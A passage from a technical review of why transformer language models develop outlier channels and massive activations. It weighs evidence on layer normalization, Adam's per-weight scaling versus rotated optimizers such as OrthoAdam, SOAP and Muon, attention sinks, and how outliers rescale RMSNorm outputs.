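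He et al. suggest a more specific reason why normalization could promote outliers. Without normalization, doubling the residual stream doubles what a block adds to it. With normalization before the values or the feed-forward block, the update no longer depends on the size of the stream. The two designs with the lowest kurtosis, 2.5 and 4.3, both keep updates proportional to the stream. But so does the model with a kurtosis of 64.0, so proportional updates aren't enough to prevent outliers.

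Cleaner evidence comes from the 1.2-billion-parameter model with Outlier Protected blocks, which had no normalization layer before its final prediction step. When He and colleagues added a LayerNorm there, kurtosis rose in the last few blocks, directly before the new layer, and hardly changed in earlier ones. The rise was small compared with the outliers in a pre-norm model, but nothing else in the design had changed, so normalization evidently can increase outliers in the blocks before it.

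Layer normalization can also contribute to uneven channels without attention. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a six-layer network of feed-forward blocks to classify small images. Versions with pre-norm had higher kurtosis than versions without it under the same optimizer, with peaks around 40 in individual layers. The network has no softmax over tokens and no first token, so neither an attention sink nor a massive activation on a first token can explain the difference. However, a kurtosis of 40 is modest for a network with 1,024 channels, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the much larger outliers in language models.

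Early in training, a pre-norm image transformer with 86 million parameters reached an average kurtosis of about 20, compared with 4.5 for the Outlier Protected version, which has no normalization. The pre-norm model's kurtosis then fell sharply and ended below that of the Outlier Protected version. Any effect normalization has on outliers therefore depends on the task and the stage of training.

### Models built for 8-bit training

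Engineers training models in 8-bit floating point (FP8) have reason to avoid large activations, because the format covers only a narrow range of values. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Outlier Protected block to create FOG, a family of models designed for FP8 training. (Schlag also co-authored the paper that introduced that block.) FOG models have no normalization before attention or feed-forward blocks. They trained stably with 8-bit matrix multiplications throughout their blocks, including attention.

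Over 100 billion training tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter FOG model had much lower kurtosis than a Llama-style pre-norm model, by orders of magnitude for some activations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compute kurtosis for each token and then average across tokens. With 2,048 channels and texts of 4,096 tokens, an extreme value on the first token can add at most 0.5 to that average by the usual formula. A difference of orders of magnitude must therefore involve many tokens.

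The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The Llama-style model also has a gated feed-forward block, which multiplies two computed values together and is a known source of large activations, while FOG's feed-forward block is ungated. FOG also controls attention entropy, as the Outlier Protected block does.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found that removing normalization is not enough for stable FP8 training. The original Outlier Protected design diverged early, as its QK-Norm gains grew out of control. With those gains fixed, the model trained normally until the learning rate began to fall, after about 42 billion tokens. Large values then built up in the later layers and training diverged again. An additional RMSNorm on the output of each block, applied before that output is added to the residual stream, finally kept training stable.

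So a normalization layer can also limit large values, depending on its position. On a block's input, it lets the residual stream grow without affecting the size of the block's update, while on the output it limits what the block can add. The sandwich normalization described earlier, which shrank massive activations, also normalizes the block's output. Hernández-Cano and colleagues' results thus support He and colleagues' finding that models without pre-norm can have much smaller outliers, but not the claim that normalization itself causes outliers.

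### Similar tokens and uneven channels

He and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect outliers when normalization makes different tokens look alike. It relates their version of kurtosis to the similarity between tokens. Take a table $X$ with $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Define a similarity for each pair of tokens and a corresponding quantity for each pair of channels:

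$$c_{tu} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j X_{t,j}X_{u,j}, \qquad g_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t X_{t,j}X_{t,k}$$

If all rows have the same length, $c_{tu}$ is the cosine similarity of tokens $t$ and $u$. The diagonal value $g_{jj}$ is the mean square of channel $j$. These mean squares average 1, so the kurtosis is the average of their squares, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_{jj}^2$.

The two sets of quantities are the entries of $XX^\top/d$ and $X^\top X/n$. The trace of a matrix product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

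$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X X^\top X) = \mathrm{tr}(X X^\top X X^\top).$$

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top X$, and the right side is the same sum for $XX^\top$. Dividing both by $n^2d$ and splitting off the diagonal on the left gives

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\ne k} g_{jk}^2 \;=\; d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,u} c_{tu}^2.$$

The right side is the number of channels times the average squared similarity between tokens. On the left, this total divides between kurtosis and the correlations between different channels. An example with four tokens and four channels shows the possibilities:

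| Tokens | Total | Kurtosis | Channel correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal: (2,0,0,0), (0,2,0,0), (0,0,2,0), (0,0,0,2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identical, all (2,0,0,0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Identical, all (1,1,1,1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

When the tokens are orthogonal, the total is too low for any channel to be an outlier. When the tokens become identical, the total rises to 4, and the increase can come from either term. He and colleagues argue that a higher total tends to raise kurtosis, but they acknowledge that the channel correlations could rise instead, as in the last row.

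The pressure is weak if nothing favors individual channels. He and colleagues consider a case where the entries are normally distributed, the channels are independent and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. For many tokens, the expected kurtosis is $1+2\rho^2$, which reaches only 3 even when the tokens are identical. In a model with 2,048 channels, the total would then be about 2,048, and nearly all of it would consist of correlations between channels. Kurtosis above 1,000 must therefore have a further cause.

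The identity is stricter in the opposite direction. Kurtosis can't exceed the total, so a kurtosis of 1,000 in a model with 2,048 channels requires a root-mean-square similarity of at least 0.70. A large outlier channel makes tokens similar because they all share one large coordinate. He et al. found that kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training, and that the layers with the largest outliers had the most similar tokens. Some of this agreement follows from the identity, whatever causes the outliers.

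### Could the first token produce the same pattern?

The first tokens of different texts can all carry nearly the same massive activation, so they could raise both kurtosis and similarity even if the other tokens had nothing in common. Whether they do depends on how the study averages the similarities.

He and colleagues report the root mean square similarity between pairs of tokens for their small models, measured on the raw residual stream. Suppose the measurement pools many texts of 128 tokens, and the first tokens account for nearly all the squared size. Only about one pair in 16,000 would consist of two first tokens, but each such pair would have a similarity of about 128. The root mean square over all pairs would then be close to 1, the value for identical tokens. The first token could therefore explain the pattern in the small models, including the correlation between the two measures.

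For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues report the plain average instead, and it peaked above 0.8 in the layer with the largest outliers. If some share of the tokens holds all the squared size, the plain average can't exceed that share, however similar those tokens are. First tokens are one in 512 here, so alone they could raise the average to at most about 0.002. Most tokens in this layer must therefore have had large, similar vectors. The layer's kurtosis peaked above 1,000 at about the same time, so one channel must have been very large on many tokens besides the first. This is the paper's best evidence that its pre-norm models had outlier channels and not just massive activations.

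Shared attention to the first token could still cause those channels. If every token gives all its attention to the first one, a head adds the same vector to every token. He and colleagues note that this makes tokens more alike. A large entry in that vector would also create an outlier channel across all tokens, so the no-op account could explain how an attention sink leads to one. In one of their experiments, weakening the part of attention that mixes tokens, while letting each token keep more of its own value vector, reduced kurtosis.

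But this mechanism requires a large value vector at the sink, and heads that do nothing have small ones there. It also can't explain the outlier channels in the linear-attention model described earlier, or the uneven channels in the image classifier without attention. Shared attention may add to outlier channels in ordinary transformers, but outlier channels don't depend on it.

Neither similar tokens nor normalization alone explains why the large values collect in single channels. A rotation can turn token vectors of (2,0,0,0) into (1,1,1,1), which removes the outlier channel but leaves the similarities between tokens unchanged. RMSNorm without gains also treats the two cases alike, because it only divides each vector by its size, which rotation doesn't change. Outliers form even without LayerNorm's gains, biases and mean subtraction, which do treat channels individually. In He and colleagues'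 gain-free models, optimizers that work in rotated coordinates produced more similar tokens but lower kurtosis. The preference for single channels must therefore come largely from how the optimizer updates the weights.

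## Does the Adam optimizer cause outlier channels?

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, is probably the main reason large values line up with single channels. It scales the step for each weight separately, so it can favor single channels even when the architecture doesn't. Models trained with optimizers without this bias have few or no outlier channels by the usual measures, but those measures miss a large value that is spread over many channels. Another property of Adam, unrelated to channels, may help massive activations grow.

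### How Adam chooses its steps

The gradient contains one number for each weight in the model. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

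Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) calls this scaling diagonal because every weight has its own running scale. AdamW, the standard version for language models, also applies weight decay.

If the gradient is steady, $m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v_t}$ equals its magnitude, so Adam moves the weight by $\eta$ however small the gradient is. For two weights with a steady gradient of (1, 0.01), the table shows the step in units of $-\eta$, first computed in the original axes, then computed in axes rotated by 45 degrees and converted back to the original axes.

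| Optimizer | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0.01) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

In the turned axes, the gradient has components of about 0.71 and 0.70. Adam scales both to 1, and the two steps add up to 1.41 along the first original axis and cancel along the second. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, even though the loss is the same.

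In a transformer, those axes line up with the channels. Each weight in the matrix that writes a block's output to the residual stream contributes to exactly one channel, so scaling weights separately also treats channels separately.

The example shows only that Adam can treat channels individually. It doesn't explain why outliers form, because in the original axes Adam evened out the two steps, which would seem to spread growth over the channels instead of concentrating it.

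### Why single channels are a puzzle

Every block reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix. Suppose we rotate the stream, replacing each row $h$ with $hR$ for some rotation matrix $R$, and rotate each reading matrix $W$ to compensate. The block then receives

$$(hR)(R^\top W) = hW,$$

as before. If we also rotate everything that writes to the stream, the model makes the same predictions, although the numbers in its residual stream have changed.

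*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why outlier channels are surprising. If no set of axes is special, a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length to each of the $d$ channels. The paper's 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 channels, so a feature of length 100 should have added about 3 to a typical channel. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels had at least one value above 6 in a test of about 131,000 tokens.

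They confirmed the alignment by computing the kurtosis of each token's activations and averaging across tokens. A vector that points in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and the model's average was far higher. After a random rotation of the same activations, the average fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation did not change the vectors' lengths, but their largest components no longer lined up with individual channels.

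Elhage and colleagues then looked for what broke the symmetry. They made the normalization symmetric by replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels, but the outliers were at least as strong.

Rounding error was another possible cause, since computers add numbers of very different sizes less accurately. The researchers rotated all the matrices of a trained model that used this symmetric normalization. The loss was about 3.02 and changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. Rounding during prediction therefore doesn't make the original channels special.

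Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation for every block, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and each write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model.

| Rotations | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the axes where the blocks compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High, since the axes are the same |
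| One shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

When the blocks shared a rotation, the outliers moved to the axes in which the blocks store their weights. We would expect this if Adam caused the alignment, because Adam scales each weight separately in those axes. When the rotations were independent, Adam still scaled each weight separately, but the outliers nearly disappeared. Adam's per-weight scaling thus seems to matter mainly when many layers share the same axes and can reinforce one another's large channels.

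Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally. They reached it by ruling out alternatives, and did not train a model with a different optimizer.

### Training without Adam

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them weight by weight. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD.

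The SGD model reached the same loss, so we can't attribute its low kurtosis to poor learning. But it needed about 16 times as many steps, which is practical only for a very small model. The comparison also doesn't separate massive activations from outlier channels. Caples and Neuhaus plot activations from the exclamation mark at the end of a short sentence, and punctuation, like the first token, can carry massive activations.

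*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies the same symmetry in a much simpler model, a product of two matrices $UV^\top$. The paired columns of $U$ and $V$ act as channels, because rotating both matrices in the same way leaves the product unchanged. Gradient descent and momentum preserve this symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, do not. Unlike Adam, gradient descent favors solutions that use few directions when the weights start small. The optimizer can therefore change which solution a model finds, as well as the axes that express it.

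### The two-by-two experiment

Kaul and colleagues tested attention and the optimizer separately. For attention, they added 1 to the softmax denominator, a change they call softmax-1. For the optimizer, they designed OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's calculation but carries it out in rotated axes. At each step it does the following:

1. It multiplies the gradient by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, chosen once for each parameter matrix or vector and then fixed.
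2. It updates Adam's two running averages and computes the step in these rotated axes.
3. It multiplies the step by $Q^\top$ to return to the original axes, and then changes the weights.

The network itself is unchanged, and the finished model needs no rotation. All the models in the main experiment use an RMSNorm with a single gain, so neither normalization nor the optimizer should favor individual channels when training uses OrthoAdam. For GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, the four combinations gave these results, averaged over layers:

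| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 brought the first token's kurtosis close to that of the other tokens, which barely changed. OrthoAdam had a large effect on the other tokens and a small one on the first. The pattern was the same in the models with 60 million parameters. Softmax-1 alone lowered kurtosis from 314 to 106 on the first token and raised it slightly, from 78 to 81, on the others. OrthoAdam alone lowered it to 261 on the first token and to 11 on the others.

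This is the best direct evidence that massive activations and outlier channels have different causes, because each intervention mainly affected one of them in models that otherwise had the same design and training data. The survival of outlier channels in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next is much weaker evidence, since those models differ from others in many ways.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract, and from 352 to 3.0 on the other tokens. At this size and at 350 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues trained only the ordinary model and the one with both changes. The results from these larger models show that the combination works, but not which change removed which outliers.

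OrthoAdam made predictions only slightly worse, raising perplexity by 0.1 to 0.5 in this experiment's four GPT-2 pairs with the same softmax. This is consistent with Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), who found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. Adam's dependence on the original axes may therefore help learning, even if outlier channels are only a side effect.

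### Where the separation is less clean

The Llama2 model with 130 million parameters doesn't fit the pattern:

| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 |

OrthoAdam alone changed nothing here, although Kaul and colleagues write that each of their methods significantly reduces outliers. The largest activations and the share of attention on the first token are also within about 2% of the ordinary model's. It would be surprising for models trained with different optimizers to match this closely, so the row may contain a mistake.

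If the row is correct, the outlier channels in this model also depended on attention, because OrthoAdam removed them only when softmax-1 let the heads do nothing. Either ordinary softmax or Adam's usual axes would then be enough to maintain them. Repeating this single run would help settle whether the separation in GPT-2 extends to Llama models.

In GPT-2 trained with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the first token's kurtosis was still 446. If nothing in the model or its training distinguished channels, the massive activation would point in a random direction and its kurtosis would be about 3, so something must still have favored single channels.

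A 768 by 768 weight matrix has about 590,000 entries, so a full orthogonal matrix $Q$ acting on all of them would have about 348 billion. Any practical version of OrthoAdam therefore needs a smaller or more structured rotation, which might leave some preference for the original axes.

Kaul and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with other combinations of normalization and optimizer. These runs were shorter, with 5 billion tokens for most models and 40 billion for those trained with SGD. In the table, "shared gain" means one gain for all channels.

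| Normalization | Optimizer | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Adam | No | 26.9 | 264 | 1,104 |
| LayerNorm | Adam | Yes | 26.5 | 245 | 649 |
| RMSNorm, gain per channel | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
| RMSNorm, shared gain | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSNorm, shared gain | RMSProp | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| RMSNorm, shared gain | SGD with momentum | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
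| RMSNorm, shared gain | SGD without momentum | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| RMSNorm, shared gain | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| RMSNorm, shared gain | OrthoAdam | No | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| RMSNorm, gain per channel | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |
| LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.6 | 188 | 515 |

Adam's separate scaling of each weight's gradient seems to matter much more than its averaging of past gradients. SGD with momentum also averages past gradients, but its kurtosis was only 5.0. RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by its running size but doesn't average the gradients themselves, reached 70.5. Adam, which does both, had the highest kurtosis.

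Giving each channel its own gain raised kurtosis from 3.0 to 381 under OrthoAdam. Per-channel gains break the network's symmetry, so single channels can become useful even when the optimizer has no preferred axes. Models trained with Adam and a shared gain also had outliers. Adam and per-channel gains were therefore each sufficient to produce outliers in these experiments.

First-token values aren't reported separately for these shorter runs. The 323 for OrthoAdam without softmax-1 is much closer to the longer run's 446 on the first token than to its 20 on the others, so the first token may count heavily in the average. We therefore can't be sure that the per-channel gains brought back large values on every token.

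Changing the position encoding or removing the feed-forward biases didn't remove the outliers or the attention sink. Kurtosis was 292 with biases and 264 without, 283 without position encoding, and 392 with the rotary encoding that Llama uses. But when Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the sink moved from the first token to the fifth. Preventing tokens from attending to later ones therefore helps determine which token becomes the sink, whereas nothing comparable selects a token for an outlier channel.

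### Smaller steps and learned rotations

He et al. reached a similar conclusion about Adam by adjusting its settings gradually. In their small models, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing learning. They also split each change in kurtosis into terms that depend on different powers of the learning rate, and found that the terms with higher powers drove the increase. This would explain why small steps help. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps leaves the total contribution of a linear term about the same, but halves that of a quadratic term.

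Increasing $\epsilon$ makes Adam behave more like SGD for weights with small gradients. If a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, Adam with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ moves it by 99% of the learning rate each step, almost as far as a weight with a gradient of 1. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, Adam moves it by only 9%. In a pre-norm model with 7 billion parameters, this change lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but learning became much slower.

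SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in rotated axes, avoids this drawback. Unlike OrthoAdam, which uses random rotations, SOAP derives its rotations from the gradients and keeps updating them. He and colleagues found that SOAP greatly reduced outliers in gain-free pre-norm models with 130 million parameters. Replacing AdaFactor, another optimizer with separate scales, with a rotated version had the same effect. The reduction thus comes from the rotation and doesn't depend on the details of AdamW.

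They then combined these changes in three versions of OPT-125m. The table gives the kurtosis of the channels' root mean squares after training, averaged over layers. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that $\epsilon$ is back to $10^{-8}$ in the last row.

| Training | Pre-norm | Pre-norm with gated attention | Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
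| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

In the ordinary pre-norm model, SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. This model's LayerNorm has per-channel gains, so such gains don't always bring outliers back when the optimizer works in rotated axes. The result may differ from the one with OrthoAdam because the two optimizers differ in many respects and He and colleagues use a different version of kurtosis.

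Kurtosis stayed at 12 or below when the Outlier Protected block was trained with AdamW, and at 5.1 when a pre-norm model was trained with SOAP. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm and diagonal adaptive optimizers. This explanation fits the table better than either factor alone, since changing either one was enough to prevent the most extreme values.

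The gated model trained with SOAP had a kurtosis of 16.7, compared with 5.1 for SOAP alone. This is harder to explain, because if attention and the optimizer caused separate outliers, combining the gate with SOAP should have lowered kurtosis further. Pooled kurtosis can't show whether the gated model's remaining outliers were on a few tokens or on all of them.

He et al. also compared SGD with Adam in an image classifier without attention, which trained at similar speeds with both. Adam produced more outliers there too, so its effect doesn't require attention.

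### Muon at a larger scale

Muon is another optimizer that doesn't prefer particular axes. It treats the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, describe the step by writing this matrix as a combination of directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

$$M_t = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W = UV^\top$$

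Muon keeps the singular vectors of the momentum matrix and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. For a matrix with the single column (1, 0.01), Muon steps almost entirely along the first axis. If we rotate the matrix, the step rotates with it.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Muon on a trillion tokens. Their method added 2% training overhead. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. This shows that a language model doesn't need outliers in single channels even after long training, which the small experiments with SGD could not establish.

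The result doesn't isolate Muon's effect, because Park and colleagues also used an RMSNorm with a single gain for all channels and added a learned projection after the token embeddings to redistribute large values. Each of the three changes removes a possible cause of a bias toward single channels. The projection may matter because embeddings go directly into the residual stream. According to Xu, practical setups with Muon train many parameters outside the hidden layers with AdamW, and the embeddings could then reintroduce Adam's bias toward single channels.

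Muon doesn't reliably remove outliers that already exist. In *S2D* (2026), Chavan, Lele and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image encoder pretrained with AdamW. Large outliers remained in one of its feed-forward layers whether they used AdamW or Muon. This is compatible with Adam having helped create the outliers, because an optimizer without preferred axes, such as Muon, has no built-in tendency to move large values into or out of a single channel.

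The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training a language model with Muon from the start. It also concerns values inside the feed-forward block, just before a nonlinear function that acts on each value separately. That function makes the axes special by design, so the symmetry of the residual stream doesn't apply there.

### Removed, or only spread out?

Chavan and colleagues describe the output of a weight matrix in a way that separates the size of a large value from its position. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_r$, its output in channel $i$ for an input $x$ is

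$$A_i = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_{ir}\,(v_r^\top x).$$

Each singular direction of the matrix contributes one term to the output of channel $i$. In that term, the singular value $\sigma_r$ determines how strongly the matrix amplifies the input direction $v_r$, and $u_{ir}$ determines how much of the result goes to channel $i$. Rotating the output changes $u_{ir}$ but not $\sigma_r$. For the largest activations in one layer of SigLIP2, a single singular direction accounted for 88% of the summed magnitude of these terms. In CLIP, an earlier encoder with the same architecture and less pretraining, the share was 18%.

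An outlier channel requires a direction along which activations are large and a reason for that direction to line up with the channel. Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes can explain the alignment, but it doesn't by itself explain why activations are large along that direction. Kurtosis doesn't measure whether removing the alignment also made them smaller.

Symmetry makes this problem worse. Suppose rotating the activation space makes no difference to the network, the distribution of its starting weights or the optimizer. Training is then equally likely to produce a given model or any rotated copy of it, so a dominant direction will almost certainly be spread over many channels. Kurtosis will be about 3 even if the activations along that direction are enormous. The low kurtosis with SGD is good evidence that Adam aligns dominant directions with individual channels, but we can infer almost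 nothing from it about how large the activations along those directions are.

The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues still had dominant directions. With one shared rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the axes where the blocks compute.

The largest activations in Kaul and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so if it turns a single large value into a random direction across $d$ channels, the largest component should be about $3.4/\sqrt d$ of the original value in models of this size. With 768 channels, it should fall by a factor of about 8. The table compares this prediction with the observed fall between models that both use softmax-1 and a shared gain. The first three rows cover tokens other than the first, and the last covers the shorter run.

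| Model | Largest value, Adam | Largest value, OrthoAdam | Observed fall | Fall from spreading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 259 | 88 | 2.9 times | About 7 times |
| GPT-2, 130M | 968 | 262 | 3.7 times | About 8 times |
| Llama2, 130M | 1,230 | 157 | 7.8 times | About 8 times |
| GPT-2, 130M, shorter run | 432 | 43.5 | 9.9 times | About 8 times |

Spreading could account for nearly all of the fall in every case. The vectors in the OrthoAdam models seem about as long as before, or longer, so there is little sign that OrthoAdam removed whatever made them large. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over layers and the models learned different weights. It also can't show whether the tokens still share one dominant direction or each have a long vector of their own.

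In the models of He and colleagues, rotated optimizers produced more similar tokens but lower kurtosis. This earlier finding favors a shared direction, because such a direction makes tokens similar whichever axes it lies along.

In the GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2,048 channels, spreading would reduce the largest values by a factor of about 12. They fell by a factor of 53 on ordinary tokens and 312 on the first, so something also shortened the vectors, especially on the first token. The first-token result fits the no-op account, because this model used softmax-1 as well as OrthoAdam. We can't tell what shortened the vectors on ordinary tokens without a model that had only one of the two changes.

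### Does Adam also build massive activations?

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that Adam can matter for massive activations too. They trained very small transformers on an artificial task with 64 characters. After most characters, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters, the model has to copy the character before the trigger. An attention head is therefore useful only after a trigger.

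As the no-op account predicts, the head attended mainly to the start token when it had nothing to add, and that token's value vector became small. In models with three layers, the start token's row in the residual stream also became very long. Guo and colleagues then changed the optimizer and the attention function separately:

| Attention | Optimizer | Attention sink | Unusually long row on the start token |
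|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax | SGD | Yes | No |
| ReLU | Adam | No | No |

ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of zero. The long row appeared only with both softmax and Adam, while the sink required softmax but not Adam. This makes it harder to attribute massive activations to attention and outlier channels to the optimizer as separate causes.

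Spreading can't explain this result, because Guo and colleagues measured the length of the row, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam must have made the row longer in these models, in addition to any effect it had on how that length was divided among channels.

Adam's step size is a likely reason. As a model learns, the gradient on a weight can become very small while still pointing the same way. SGD's steps then shrink in proportion, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, so its steps stay nearly as large. A value can therefore keep growing long after further growth has stopped making much difference to the loss. In the toy models, the length of the start token's row grew linearly with training. The first token's row did the same in OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model whose developers published weights from many stages of training. The OLMo result can't show whether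 Adam caused this growth, because there is no matching model trained with SGD.

OrthoAdam changes Adam's axes but keeps this way of setting the step size, whereas SGD changes both. This difference could reconcile the toy models with the two-by-two experiment, in which switching to OrthoAdam alone left most of the massive activation on GPT-2's first token intact. The SGD models of Kaul and colleagues can't be used to test this idea because they all used softmax-1, which shrinks massive activations anyway.

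A more direct test would be to train a language model with ordinary softmax and a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights in a matrix. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Adam with a shared scale preserves the rotation symmetry. If the first token's row still became very long, Adam's step size would be the more likely cause. If the row stayed short, scaling each weight separately would matter for massive activations as well as outlier channels.

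## What do outlier channels do for the model?

Outlier channels probably help trained models in two ways, but there is little evidence that a model needs them for either. A large value in one channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, which could let the model control how strongly a block responds to a token. In the last layer, some outlier channels raise the probability of frequent words. But several kinds of model without large values concentrated in single channels predict text about as well as ordinary ones. Outlier channels could therefore be by-products of training that the rest of the network has learned to use.

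### How one channel rescales the others

Qiu and colleagues proposed the first function in January 2026 and call it outlier-driven rescaling. It works through RMSNorm's divisor, which a large entry in one channel raises for the whole row. Suppose one of 4,096 channels holds the value $M$ and every other channel has size 1. After normalization, and before the gains, the other channels have size

$$\sqrt{\frac{4096}{4095+M^2}}.$$

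| Outlier before RMSNorm | Outlier's share of the row's squared length | Outlier after RMSNorm | Other channels after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 50% | 45 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 91% | 61 | 0.30 |
| 2,600 | 99.9% | 64 | 0.025 |

An outlier's effect depends only on the ratio between its size and that of the other channels. An outlier of 64 slightly shrinks the other values in the row, while one of 2,600 nearly erases the token's content.

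The outlier changes how the row's length is divided among the channels, but not the length itself. RMSNorm without gains always returns a row with a root mean square of 1. For the block to receive a smaller input overall, the model also has to suppress the outlier after normalization, for example through the tiny gains described earlier. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound that includes both steps:

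$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\big) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

Here $r$ is the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the row, $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest gain, and $\epsilon$ is the outlier's gain as a fraction of the largest. If $\epsilon=1$, the bound is $\gamma_{\max}$, whatever the size of the outlier. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, an outlier of magnitude 64 lowers the bound by 29%.

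A constant outlier preserves some information about the size of a token's other activations, which RMSNorm would otherwise discard. If the outlier is always 64 and the other channels have size $s$, they leave RMSNorm with a size of about $s/\sqrt{s^2+1}$, which is 0.45 for $s=0.5$, 0.71 for $s=1$ and 0.89 for $s=2$. Without the outlier, it would be 1 in all three cases. The outlier therefore shrinks the other channels by a factor that varies between tokens if the size of those channels does. This is more useful than shrinking every token by the same factor, which the model could do by making the next weight matrix smaller.

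Qiu and colleagues did not test whether models use outlier channels this way, or explain why rescaling would help training. Rescaling may damp gradients, as Chen, Lin and Yao proposed for massive activations. An outlier channel would do this on every token, but Chen, Lin and Yao's experiments concern the gradient that collects at the sink.

### Is rescaling the same as doing nothing?

Qiu and colleagues see outlier channels as the counterpart of attention sinks. A sink receives a large share of the softmax weight, which leaves less for the other tokens, but it adds little itself because its value vector is small. Similarly, an outlier channel takes up much of the row's length in RMSNorm, leaving less for the other channels, while its small gain limits its own contribution.

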